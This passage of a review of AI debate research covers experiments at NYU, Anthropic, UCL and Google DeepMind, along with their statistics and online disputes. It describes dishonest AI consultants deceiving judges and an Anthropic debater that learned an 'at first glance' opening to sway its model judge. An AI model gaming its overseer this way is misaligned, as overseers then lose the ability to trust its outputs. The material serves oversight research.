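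### What consultancy was meant to represent

The group introduced consultancy in this study as its worst case of RLHF. Michael and colleagues pointed to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to, as an early sign that RLHF can reward answers for sounding right. They created dishonesty directly by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right half of the time, no better than guessing.

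The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct. To match the amount of text in a debate round, a consultant could write 1,500 characters per turn and quote 500. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, as in a debate.

This gave a persistent judge a reasonable chance of catching a dishonest consultant. Judges learned to ask for quotations from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned, or to describe how the other answer might be true and ask the consultant to disprove it. Dishonest consultants learned to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, but they still deceived the judge only 40% of the time.

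A weaker comparison would have made debate look better. But the study had no equivalent of open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Google DeepMind tested that later.

### Accuracy, length and confidence

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions. In about two-fifths of them, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were still human. Michael and colleagues published the confidence intervals only as error bars on a graph, so the intervals below come from applying Wilson's formula for a proportion to the published accuracies and sample sizes.

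| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | 95% interval | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 78–89% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 64–82% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 68–86% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 70–88% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct, so even a perfect judge would not have reached 100%. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' own ratings of the questions to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. Judges of human debates fell 8.5 points short of this estimated ceiling, and judges of human consultancies about 18 points short.

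Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, which matches the paper's statement that they were 68% as long. Judges saved less reading than this suggests, because debaters used more of their allowance in each round. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. The difference in quotation was larger, as debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggested that a consultant has to back up everything with evidence because the judge has no other reason to believe it, while a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent cannot refute it.

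The judges' scores were much less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50% would score −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. Judges in the other conditions chose the right answer at least 74% of the time but still averaged below −1, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses about 6.6 points before any penalty for length.

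The last column of the table measures this problem. It groups judgments by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, so zero is perfect. The figure is lower for human debate than for consultancy, which is encouraging, but the measure tends to run higher in small samples and there were fewer consultancies. Debate judges were still overconfident when they claimed to be at least 95% sure. They were right 88% of the time in those cases, only slightly more often than in human debates as a whole, so trusting debate only when the judge felt certain would improve accuracy little.

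### GPT-4 and the effect of skill

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy. The model was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it much worse than human debaters at answering its opponent's arguments.

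GPT-4 was even worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the correct one. They discovered that a model defending a false answer might reveal the true one if asked to summarise the story. Michael and colleagues thought its training to be helpful and honest might be partly responsible. They also acknowledged that a better prompt might have improved its performance.

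Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. The researchers concluded that if that pattern continued as AI systems became more persuasive, debate would become more useful just as ordinary supervision became less reliable. This trend matters more for the 2018 proposal than the ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy, because debate is meant for systems more capable than any that existed in 2023.

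The evidence for the pattern is weak. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. A rough test of both together, using the published accuracies, gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 13% of the time. The comparison also covers only two levels of skill, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. Students assigned to lie tried to win, but GPT-4 may have lacked the ability or the disposition to lie well.

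### Why judges went wrong

The researchers read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each label covers few cases.

In 11 of the failed debates (46%), the honest debater neglected important evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. A third of the failures came from stopping too soon, either after a single round or immediately after the judge had switched to the other answer, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Requiring one more round in these cases would be an easy remedy.

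In consultancy, the most common problem was instead that the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the evidence that mattered. This happened in 13 sessions, or 52% of the failures. Michael and colleagues argued that with more skill, honest debaters should make fewer mistakes and dishonest consultants should get better at hiding evidence. They therefore expected debate to improve with skill and consultancy to get worse, the same pattern they saw in the comparison with GPT-4.

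This argument is incomplete because dishonest debaters would also become more skilled. Studying the 24 failures shows where an honest debater could have done better, but not how many of the 130 successful debates a more skilled dishonest debater would have won. Michael and colleagues concede that high accuracy may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters, which are hard to identify because someone would have to invent the better lie and guess whether it would have worked. They thought that finding such lies might require AI debaters trained to win.

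The debates did show how judges treat lies when they aren't told how to. Irving and colleagues had wanted one exposed flaw to decide a debate. Michael and colleagues instead told judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, since an honest debater might have misread the story. Judges still usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. But a dishonest debater could sometimes persuade the judge that the honest one had lied, and at least one honest debater lied deliberately, believing it would help.

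The team did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, which is unsurprising when both debaters can look up any disputed passage.

### Why it worked this time

The paper gives three explanations for succeeding where the 2022 studies had failed. First, the debates had no fixed length, so debaters who might always face another round had more reason to avoid claims their opponent could expose. The writers in the 2022 studies knew the exchange would end after one or two rounds. Second, judges could ask questions, so the debaters could address whatever was confusing them. Third, the judges could not read the story themselves, so they had to rely on the debaters. Judges who can skim a text may learn enough from it to ignore the arguments.

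All of these explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because every human debate in 2023 had all three features. So did every consultancy, except that the consultant had no opponent. Testing the explanations would require, for example, fixed-length debates with the story hidden, or open-ended debates with a judge who could skim the story. The failures from stopping early are consistent with longer debates helping, but there were only eight. The pilot debates without judge participation support the value of questions, but Michael and colleagues did not report accuracy for them.

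Any of several other changes might have helped. The debaters had competitive experience and practised for months. Everyone learned the correct answer after each debate, and the team met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The researchers also filtered the questions more strictly.

A more basic problem with treating the studies as a failure followed by a success is that they compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether written arguments helped judges who already had the story and quotations chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts were better than one unreliable expert. They did not test judges who had 90 seconds or five minutes with the story, or judges who saw both debaters' quotations without the arguments. The results therefore don't show whether debate would have beaten consultancy in the 2022 study, or a few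 minutes of skimming in the 2023 study.

The lack of a test with quotations alone is particularly important, because the quotations could explain the 2023 result. In the single-turn study, quotations from both sides had helped judges, while the arguments around them added nothing. A debate judge sees evidence chosen by people with opposite aims, while a consultancy judge sees evidence chosen by one person, who may be hiding whatever is inconvenient. The error analysis supports this explanation, since hidden evidence was the main problem in consultancy. Consultants quoted more in total, so the amount of evidence cannot explain the difference, but its balance could. If so, having an opponent still helps, but mainly by bringing out the other side's evidence. The 2018 proposal also depends on debaters refuting each other's reasoning.

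Michael and colleagues also developed the consultancy condition late, in June 2023, four months after they had started collecting debates, and some participants joined or left in the meantime. When the team began holding regular feedback sessions, participants were already experienced at judging human debates but were still learning to handle consultants. Judges' greater practice with debate may therefore explain some of its advantage. However, most of the discussion in the feedback sessions was about consultancy and GPT-4, which would have helped judges catch up. Randomly assigning judging sessions to debate or consultancy throughout the period would have removed the problem.

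### The dispute over the size of the effect

habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, posted the paper's abstract on the AI Alignment Forum on 17 November. habryka was puzzled that dishonest consultants succeeded only 40% of the time, reasoning that a consultant who refused to answer questions would leave the judge guessing and win half the time. Julian Michael, the lead author, explained that this would not work because the judge knew which answer the consultant was supposed to defend, so silence would reveal that the consultant was lying.

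A commenter made a more serious objection. The abstract calls debate "promising", and the commenter suspected that academic incentives would have led the researchers to say so whatever they had found. Given the wide error bars, a p-value of 0.04, and only one significant difference in accuracy among four conditions, the commenter thought readers should treat the result as effectively negative. The commenter had never been optimistic about debate but had still expected a larger benefit, and was glad someone had run the experiment.

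Michael replied that he considered the result positive and would have said otherwise in the paper if he did not. He mentioned the group's two earlier null results, and another reader said that a group determined to present everything as a success would not have stated in its papers' titles that debate does not help.

Michael also explained why a large effect was unlikely. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, so the sample had to be small. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read, because the team needed a new gap in knowledge for every question a judge answered. A determined judge could also do fairly well by questioning a consultant. He thought the benefit of debate was best seen as a combination of accuracy and efficiency, which was why the scoring rule penalised extra rounds.

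On the statistics, Michael said that the team had expected human debate and human consultancy to differ and had treated this as their main comparison. They had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Four conditions form six pairs, so a common correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and this result is not close to that. Researchers do not normally correct a single comparison chosen in advance, so his answer is a good one if readers accept his account of the plan. The paper's whole argument concerns this comparison, which makes his account believable, but he gave it only after the results were public.

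The commenter's objection to the sample size was stronger. Judges were wrong in 24 of 154 debates and 25 of 96 consultancies. A standard test on those numbers gives a p-value of 0.043, in line with the published figure. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised it to 0.059, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

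The sessions were not fully independent either, since the same people judged many of them and several debates were often about the same story. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value rose to 0.0487. That analysis did not adjust separately for stories or debaters, although a simpler check suggested that the story had little effect on whether judges were right.

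The best single estimate from the data still favors debate by ten points, which would mean about 40% fewer wrong answers than in consultancy, a substantial improvement. But the experiment was too small to measure the difference well. If the true difference were ten points, a study of this size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Michael's reasons for expecting a small effect help explain why an experiment might miss one, but they do not make this estimate more reliable. Small studies that do reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, so the real benefit on these questions may well be less than ten points. The finding that debates need fewer rounds is much more secure, with a p-value below 0.0001.

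The earlier null results are better evidence against the accusation of spin than against the statistical objection. This was the group's third attempt to make debate work on QuALITY, and repeated attempts make a chance success more likely. In the group's favour, the longer format was not arbitrary. After their first study, Parrish and colleagues had suggested debates with several turns, and Christiano had publicly predicted that such debates could handle these questions. The result supports his prediction, but not very strongly.

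Michael and another author also argued that debate could do better than 84%, because many of the judges' mistakes were careless. The other author guessed that more careful judging could raise accuracy to at least 90%, and said that the two of them were the most accurate judges. Those two judges had been right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. Their record shows that careful people can judge these debates very well, but it also means that the 84% depended partly on two researchers who knew what the experiment was meant to test. Without their debates, accuracy falls to about 80%. Comparing that with the 74% for all consultancies would be unfair, since the consultancy figure still includes any sessions the same two people judged, but the gap between debate and consultancy does depend noticeably on who was judging.

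In the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman was less hopeful about further gains on these stories. He noted that reaching 84% had taken many months of intensive effort and that there might be few easy improvements left. The group was already turning to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by people with PhD-level training, which capable non-specialists struggle to answer even with a search engine. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael later repeated that the human experiment covered only one kind of task, but he still took it as evidence that people should use debate for hard tasks once AI systems could argue well enough for the choice to matter.

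## Anthropic and University College London, 2023–2024: language models debating a hidden text

In the 2023 study at New York University (NYU), debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued in place of people. Two overlapping projects kept the QuALITY questions and the hidden story but tried to improve the models' arguments. Anthropic trained its model Claude 2 to win debates. A team led from University College London, with several members from Anthropic, had models write many candidate arguments and used the most persuasive. In the second project, debate clearly helped both human and model judges. The team also tried debate without a hidden story and reported in an appendix that it had almost no benefit.

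### The Anthropic–NYU agenda

Anthropic's experiments followed a draft agenda by Bowman and Tamera Lanham. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) quoted the agenda's main features but warned that the draft was about nine months old and not a precise specification.

Under the agenda, two debaters, usually copies of one model, defend assigned answers to a question with two possible answers. The debate has no prescribed format. The judge and debaters train at the same time. The debaters learn through self-play what convinces the judge, and the judge learns which habits of argument lead to accurate verdicts by training on questions whose answers the experimenters know. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the debate can end undecided.

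Bowman and Lanham contrasted their design with "some versions" of the original plan, in which a debate follows a tree of arguments and the judge rules on a single disputed point. Their judge reads and weighs the whole exchange. They expected this to make debate less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others would perhaps be impossible to settle.

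That is a large concession, because in the 2018 proposal a short exchange could settle a huge question, with the judge checking only the end of one path through the arguments. A judge who has to take in the entire case cannot accept a conclusion whose justification is too long to read. The agenda's stated aim was for the judge to learn "anything that the more-capable debater could fully justify", which is close to the limit that Barnes and Christiano had reached in 2020. Bowman and Lanham included undecided debates partly because of obfuscated arguments, since a judge who can decline to rule does not have to accept an argument that nobody can check.

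Training the judge on known answers also departed from the proposal by Irving and colleagues, who had imagined a person following a short instruction, or a model imitating that person. A judge trained on known answers must be able to apply its skill to questions whose answers are not known. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training debaters and judge on some tasks, freezing the judge, and then training the debaters further on a new task to see whether the judge's verdicts became reliable there too. The 2023 experiments did not get as far as this test.

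### Training Claude 2 to debate

The experiments addressed the preliminary question of whether models as capable as Claude 2 could be of any use for research on debate. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore used a single round, in which each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's and tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance. This format resembles the single-turn study of 2022 more than the 2018 game.

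The judge, another version of Claude 2, saw the question, both answers and both arguments, but not the text. Software compared every marked quotation with the text and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Quotations with accidental errors failed this check, as did invented ones. In one published debate, the question is where a character named Dan took another named Blote. The correct answer is a prison, and the best evidence is a passage in which their machine passes through a barred door at a place where, Dan says, "they do time". The debater arguing for the prison quoted this passage, but the software marked the quotation unverified, so a judge following its instructions would have discounted it.

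The team first used best-of-N, keeping whichever candidate argument made the judge most confident in the debater's answer. It then turned to reinforcement learning. Let ℓ_A and ℓ_B be the raw scores that the judge model gives to answers A and B before it converts them into probabilities. The rewards for the debaters defending A and B are:

r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

r_B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A

The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives to A over B. One debater's gain is the other's loss, as in the 2018 game, and the reward does not depend on which answer is true. The team initially added another reward from a general preference model, but later found that it made little difference. The judge learned to name the correct answer using the answer key.

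The team trained on 1,586 questions and measured accuracy on 500 others. It also trained a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers. The results, in percentages of correct answers, were:

| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 10.7 |

The blind judge did not improve on the new questions, so the other judge had learned something more useful than guessing from the wording. Each figure in the first column averages over debaters of varying strength, which suggests the improvement came from better judging.

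The results for the debaters were less encouraging. Training and best-of-N each helped them win more often, and combining the two helped further. But when two equally strong debaters met, the judge's accuracy depended little on how strong they were. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, skill should help the honest side more, and accuracy should rise as both debaters improve. Radhakrishnan found that there was "unfortunately" no strong effect of this kind, and thought the limits of current models were a likelier explanation than a fault in debate, though the experiment didn't test this. Accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, although training the judge reduced the drop.

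A reader asked whether the debaters had learned to trick the judge. The team replied that, before they began training the judge too, the debater had picked up a simple stylistic habit. When defending a wrong answer, it began by conceding that the right one might look correct "at first glance", and the judge favored this opening regardless of what followed. Training the judge in parallel removed the problem, but the team expected to have to watch for similar ones.

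### Three rounds of argument between models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) restored the back-and-forth between debaters, over three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time after reading the earlier rounds. The researchers advised them in the prompts to set out a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second, and answer the opponent's attack in the third. Both debaters received the same prompt apart from the answer to defend, and neither was told which answer was wrong. Debaters could write up to 150 words per round and consultants up to 300, which limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words.

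As in Anthropic's experiments, only the debaters could read the story, and software verified their quotations, though this time it ignored differences in punctuation and capital letters. The researchers used only questions about science fiction stories, so that judges could not rely on real-world knowledge. They otherwise filtered the questions about as strictly as Michael and colleagues had.

In a footnote, Khan and colleagues say that their debate was inspired by the 2018 version but is "operationalised differently". Their discussion explains that their judge reads the full transcript instead of ruling on a single component, a difference Bowman and Lanham had already pointed out. Khan and colleagues also assigned the sides, fixed the number of rounds and did not train the debaters.

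The researchers created 20 debaters of different strengths without training them, by applying two techniques to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. In best-of-N, a debater wrote up to 32 candidate arguments. A scoring model that had not seen the story read each one beside a dummy reply from the opponent, and the debater used the candidate that made the scoring model most strongly favour the debater's answer. In critique-and-refine, a model that had read the story wrote criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. Best-of-N produced the more persuasive debaters. The researchers inferred that these models find it easier to recognise a good argument than to write a useful criticism.

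### From win rates to judge accuracy

Nobody using debate on a question with an unknown answer could select debaters by how often they lead judges to the truth. But anyone can count how often a debater wins. Khan and colleagues therefore defined persuasiveness as winning, whichever side a debater has to defend. They ran a tournament in which each debater met four opponents on 291 questions and argued both sides of each. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

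1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The rating scale set Claude 2.1 without best-of-N at 0. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141, which means it should beat that baseline about 69% of the time.

The researchers also gave every debater one rating for defending correct answers, E_C, and another for defending incorrect ones, E_I. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. The formula then becomes:

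accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_C − E_I)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points, and a technique that added 100 points to both ratings would not change the accuracy. Making debaters more persuasive therefore helps the judge only if they improve more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods. This makes Irving and colleagues' central claim measurable.

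In the tournament, the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each debater argue against each other on 400 different questions, and the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Best-of-N helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. The researchers suggested that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, leaving more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

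The researchers described the debate result as "weak evidence" that debate produces the truth when both sides play optimally. That caution is appropriate because a debater's rating depended most on which model it used. GPT-4-Turbo writes more persuasively than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it also reads better and so finds the right quotation more often. Better reading cannot fully explain why accuracy rose with debater skill, because accuracy also rose when the researchers applied best-of-N to a single model. But persuasiveness stopped increasing beyond 16 candidates, and the relationship between skill and accuracy weakened when the scoring model differed from the judge. Radhakrishnan had found no strong relationship on the same dataset, with debaters that had actually been trained. His debaters never replied to each other and may have covered a narrower range of ability, so the two results need not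 conflict, but neither study shows which difference mattered.

There is less evidence from human judges. In a smaller experiment with 519 judgments, people were less accurate when the debaters were weaker versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo than when the debater was GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, even though those debaters' ratings were 139 points apart and the better one was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. People and models apparently differ in what persuades them, so ratings from a model judge may be a poor guide to how accurate human judges will be.

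### How accurate the judges were

For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 supplied both the debaters and the consultants. Khan and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers:

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between an uninformed judge and an informed one. The researchers did not test people who had read the story. Pang and colleagues' readers had scored 89% on hard questions, and people should score higher on this more strictly filtered set.

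The researchers trained 30 paid workers as judges on easier questions and kept 21, choosing those whose verdicts agreed with the others' and who explained their reasoning well. They ignored accuracy on the hard questions, because people using debate in practice would have no answer key. The judges made 953 judgments. In one format they read finished transcripts, and in the other they could question the debaters or consultant after each round. Debate beat consultancy in both formats, but while the result was clearly significant with finished transcripts (p = 0.001), it was only just significant when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048).

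These judgments covered only 47 questions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of judgments on separate questions would. But the researchers had run seven smaller human experiments on other questions while developing the method. Across all the experiments, judges reading finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time, and debate did better than consultancy in every experiment that tested both. This consistency is more convincing than either p-value because the prompts, models and word limits changed between experiments.

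Human judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, which matches Michael and colleagues' disputed result with human debaters. This study had several times as many judgments, so the repeated result makes it much more likely that debate beats consultancy on these stories. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming later ran the published code on 40 questions without best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, was right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 40% of the time unaided.

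Michael and colleagues had offered flexible length and questions from the judge as two explanations for their success. In the new study, every debate stopped after three rounds, and people who could ask questions were no more accurate than people who could not. Neither feature is therefore necessary, at least when models do the arguing. The results do not count against their remaining explanation, that the story was hidden from the judge.

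Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy better than in 2023. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts on finished debates, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had seen a separately generated debate, so Khan and colleagues could not tell whether combining verdicts corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters'.

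### Quotations and arguments

Khan and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the 2023 study, giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge both debaters' quotations without the arguments. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The same order held in consultancy. Free-form arguments gave the side defending the wrong answer more ways to mislead. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find transcripts more natural to read with them.

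More rounds of argument did not help model judges either. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as well after one or two rounds as after six, and weaker judges got worse after the second round. The researchers chose three rounds to let debaters criticise each other and respond, not because accuracy was highest at that point.

The result with quotations alone is even less favourable to argument than Parrish and colleagues' 2022 findings, though it comes from a model judge and nobody repeated the test with people. Human judges also seem to have relied on quotations, as 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they mostly used them. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which was the most common cause of error. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the key evidence.

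All this strengthens the suspicion, raised in the 2023 study, that an opponent helps on QuALITY mainly by presenting evidence for the other side. That could be valuable wherever there is a document to search. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, which Irving and colleagues had also required.

### The trials without a hidden text

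Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on questions where everyone had the same information. They describe these trials in an appendix of advice to other researchers.

In one set of trials, GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge to test whether a model could improve its own answers by arguing with itself. The questions came from ten existing tests, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The judge was less accurate after a debate than GPT-4 was when it answered directly or reasoned step by step. The only exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all these tests without help, so the team also tried GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, on which it scored below 40%. The debaters did not know enough about these questions to argue persuasively.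 The researchers call this finding anecdotal and give no figures for it.

The researchers also tested debate between models of different capability, with GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than it did alone. The researchers suspected that it could not weigh arguments well enough, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

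The models also often refused to lie effectively. On questions about mathematics or general knowledge, a debater assigned the wrong answer might concede or point out the error in its own argument. Concessions reveal the right answer to the judge, so they can make debate look more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY partly because a long story usually contains some quotations that support the wrong answer, which made concessions less common. They also warned other researchers to use Elo ratings rather than the judge's accuracy to guide improvements to debaters, since the judge would be perfectly accurate if debaters always conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even though the method would be useless.

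The capability-gap trial is the closest of these experiments to the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge is less capable than the debaters. Irving and colleagues had suggested hidden information as a substitute for that gap six years earlier, and debate worked with the substitute but not with a real capability gap. The researchers' explanation, that the judge was too weak, may well be right, but a few informal trials are not enough to distinguish it from the possibility that debate does little for any judge who cannot follow the reasoning.

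### Greenblatt's objections and Valentine's test

The team announced the paper on the discussion site LessWrong in February 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, liked it but thought the abstract overstated the result by claiming that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions. He wanted the abstract to specify the QuALITY dataset and say that the debaters knew more than judges who were otherwise similar to them. He wrote that hidden-text debate was a narrow domain and seemed to rest on the assumption that AI systems and their judges would differ only in knowledge, not intelligence.

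Greenblatt also understood that there had been negative results on other tasks. He therefore thought readers should take the paper to mean "we found a case where debate works well", rather than that the team had picked an interesting task and debate had succeeded on it. He thought a more natural test would use something like physics questions and a notably weaker judge, and compare debate with letting the judge solve the problem alone.

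This criticism concerns how the team presented its findings more than the experiment itself. Greenblatt thought the choice of task was probably reasonable, and he too suspected that debate failed without hidden information because models were not yet capable enough. In his view, GPT-3.5 would be too weak to judge, while Claude or GPT-4 would be too close to the debaters in ability to measure much of an effect.

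Dan Valentine, who had run the human experiments, agreed that QuALITY was only one domain and promised to qualify the abstract. The published abstract limits the claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task" and says that the judges lack information but are otherwise as capable as the debaters. It does not mention the failed trials, but Valentine directed Greenblatt to the appendix that mentions them, and Greenblatt was glad it had been included.

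Valentine qualified the main results more than the paper does. He wrote that debate helped the GPT-4-Turbo judge enormously and Claude 2.1 only slightly, and that there was no clear signal for GPT-3.5. The paper describes debate as robust to differences in the judge's skill. In its larger comparison, on 400 questions, debate did better than consultancy with every model judge, but the benefit increased with the judge's ability.

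Valentine did not consider the failed trials strong evidence, because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had not trained any models. He thought that when a model debated itself, the transcript mostly added noise on questions the model could already answer, and that on harder questions the debaters could not produce valid arguments. He also argued that debate could be useful for oversight even if it never helped a model improve its own answers, since helping a weaker judge was much closer to the purpose.

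He then said that, once GPT-5 was available, he wanted someone to run debates with GPT-4 as the judge and the same information available to everyone, on tasks where GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 when each answered alone. If debate did not raise GPT-4's accuracy above what it achieved unaided, he wrote, "that would be an update against debate for me".

This is more precise than Christiano's prediction in 2022 that debates with several turns could handle QuALITY. Valentine named the judge, the kind of task and the comparison, and he chose conditions that removed what he thought had caused the earlier failures. He did not say how large an improvement would count as success. He also did not require debate to beat a single adviser, so GPT-4 could pass by learning useful facts from a better model, even if the opponent contributed nothing.

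Greenblatt had asked about people debating before a GPT-4 judge. Valentine expected such debaters to try strange tactics against the model, and would not be surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He said in advance that this would not trouble him much, because he would attribute it to current models being much easier than people to fool with unusual attacks. But Irving and colleagues had expected a model to judge most training debates, and Anthropic's debater had already found a phrase that swayed its judge too much. A weakness in model judges is therefore a problem for debate as a training method, even if people would not fall for the same tricks.

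Another reader thought the title could mislead people working on AI policy into believing that persuasive AI generally leads to truth, and suggested changing "leads" to "led". A different reader suspected that the models argued better for correct answers because their training had made them helpful and honest. If so, telling the truth would be less of an advantage with a model willing to deceive. The team agreed that this was a major limitation. It had tried a version of GPT-4 without that training, but the model could not follow the instructions well enough to debate.

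Another reader was surprised that the "more persuasive" models had not been trained to persuade. Valentine replied that best-of-N reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but that actual training would push the debaters much harder.

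## Google DeepMind, 2024: weaker models judging stronger ones on many kinds of task

Khan and colleagues had tested debate without a hidden text only briefly, and it had barely helped the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, made that kind of test a central part of a much larger experiment. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), large language models (LLMs) debated nine kinds of question, mostly before judges weaker than the debaters. Judges were generally more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it was seldom more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone.

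### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues considered hidden text an artificial handicap. They expected superhuman systems to surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and wanted the gap between judge and debaters to come from such abilities. They used existing tests, sampled 128 questions from each, and kept only the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer for each multiple-choice question.

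Three of the tests used a hidden text. Two were QuALITY and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In the third, the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer to each GPQA science question.

In five "closed" tests, everyone had the same information. These were ordinary GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles). In GSM8K, the two answers were short computer programs, only one of which produced the right number. In PrOntoQA, one answer was a correct chain of reasoning and the other was the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped. The ninth test, MMMU, asked college-level questions about images that everyone could see.

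Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, made the arguments in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so on MMMU it was both judge and debater, with no capability gap between the two roles.

Debates followed Khan and colleagues' three-round format, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the most persuasive of four drafts for each debater. In consultancy, the judge questioned the consultant between rounds. The team ran every consultancy twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once defending the wrong one.

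In one published example of consultancy without a text to quote, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and now claimed only that the win had happened sometime in the 1990s. The judge asked again, got another evasive answer, and correctly chose 2016.

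### Debate against consultancy, and debate against no help

Kenton and colleagues plotted the accuracies as charts and described the differences in words, with p-values for the closer ones. This is how debate compared with an unaided judge, using a 5% threshold for significance:

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
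| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, the difference between debate and an unaided judge was not significant either (p = 0.11).

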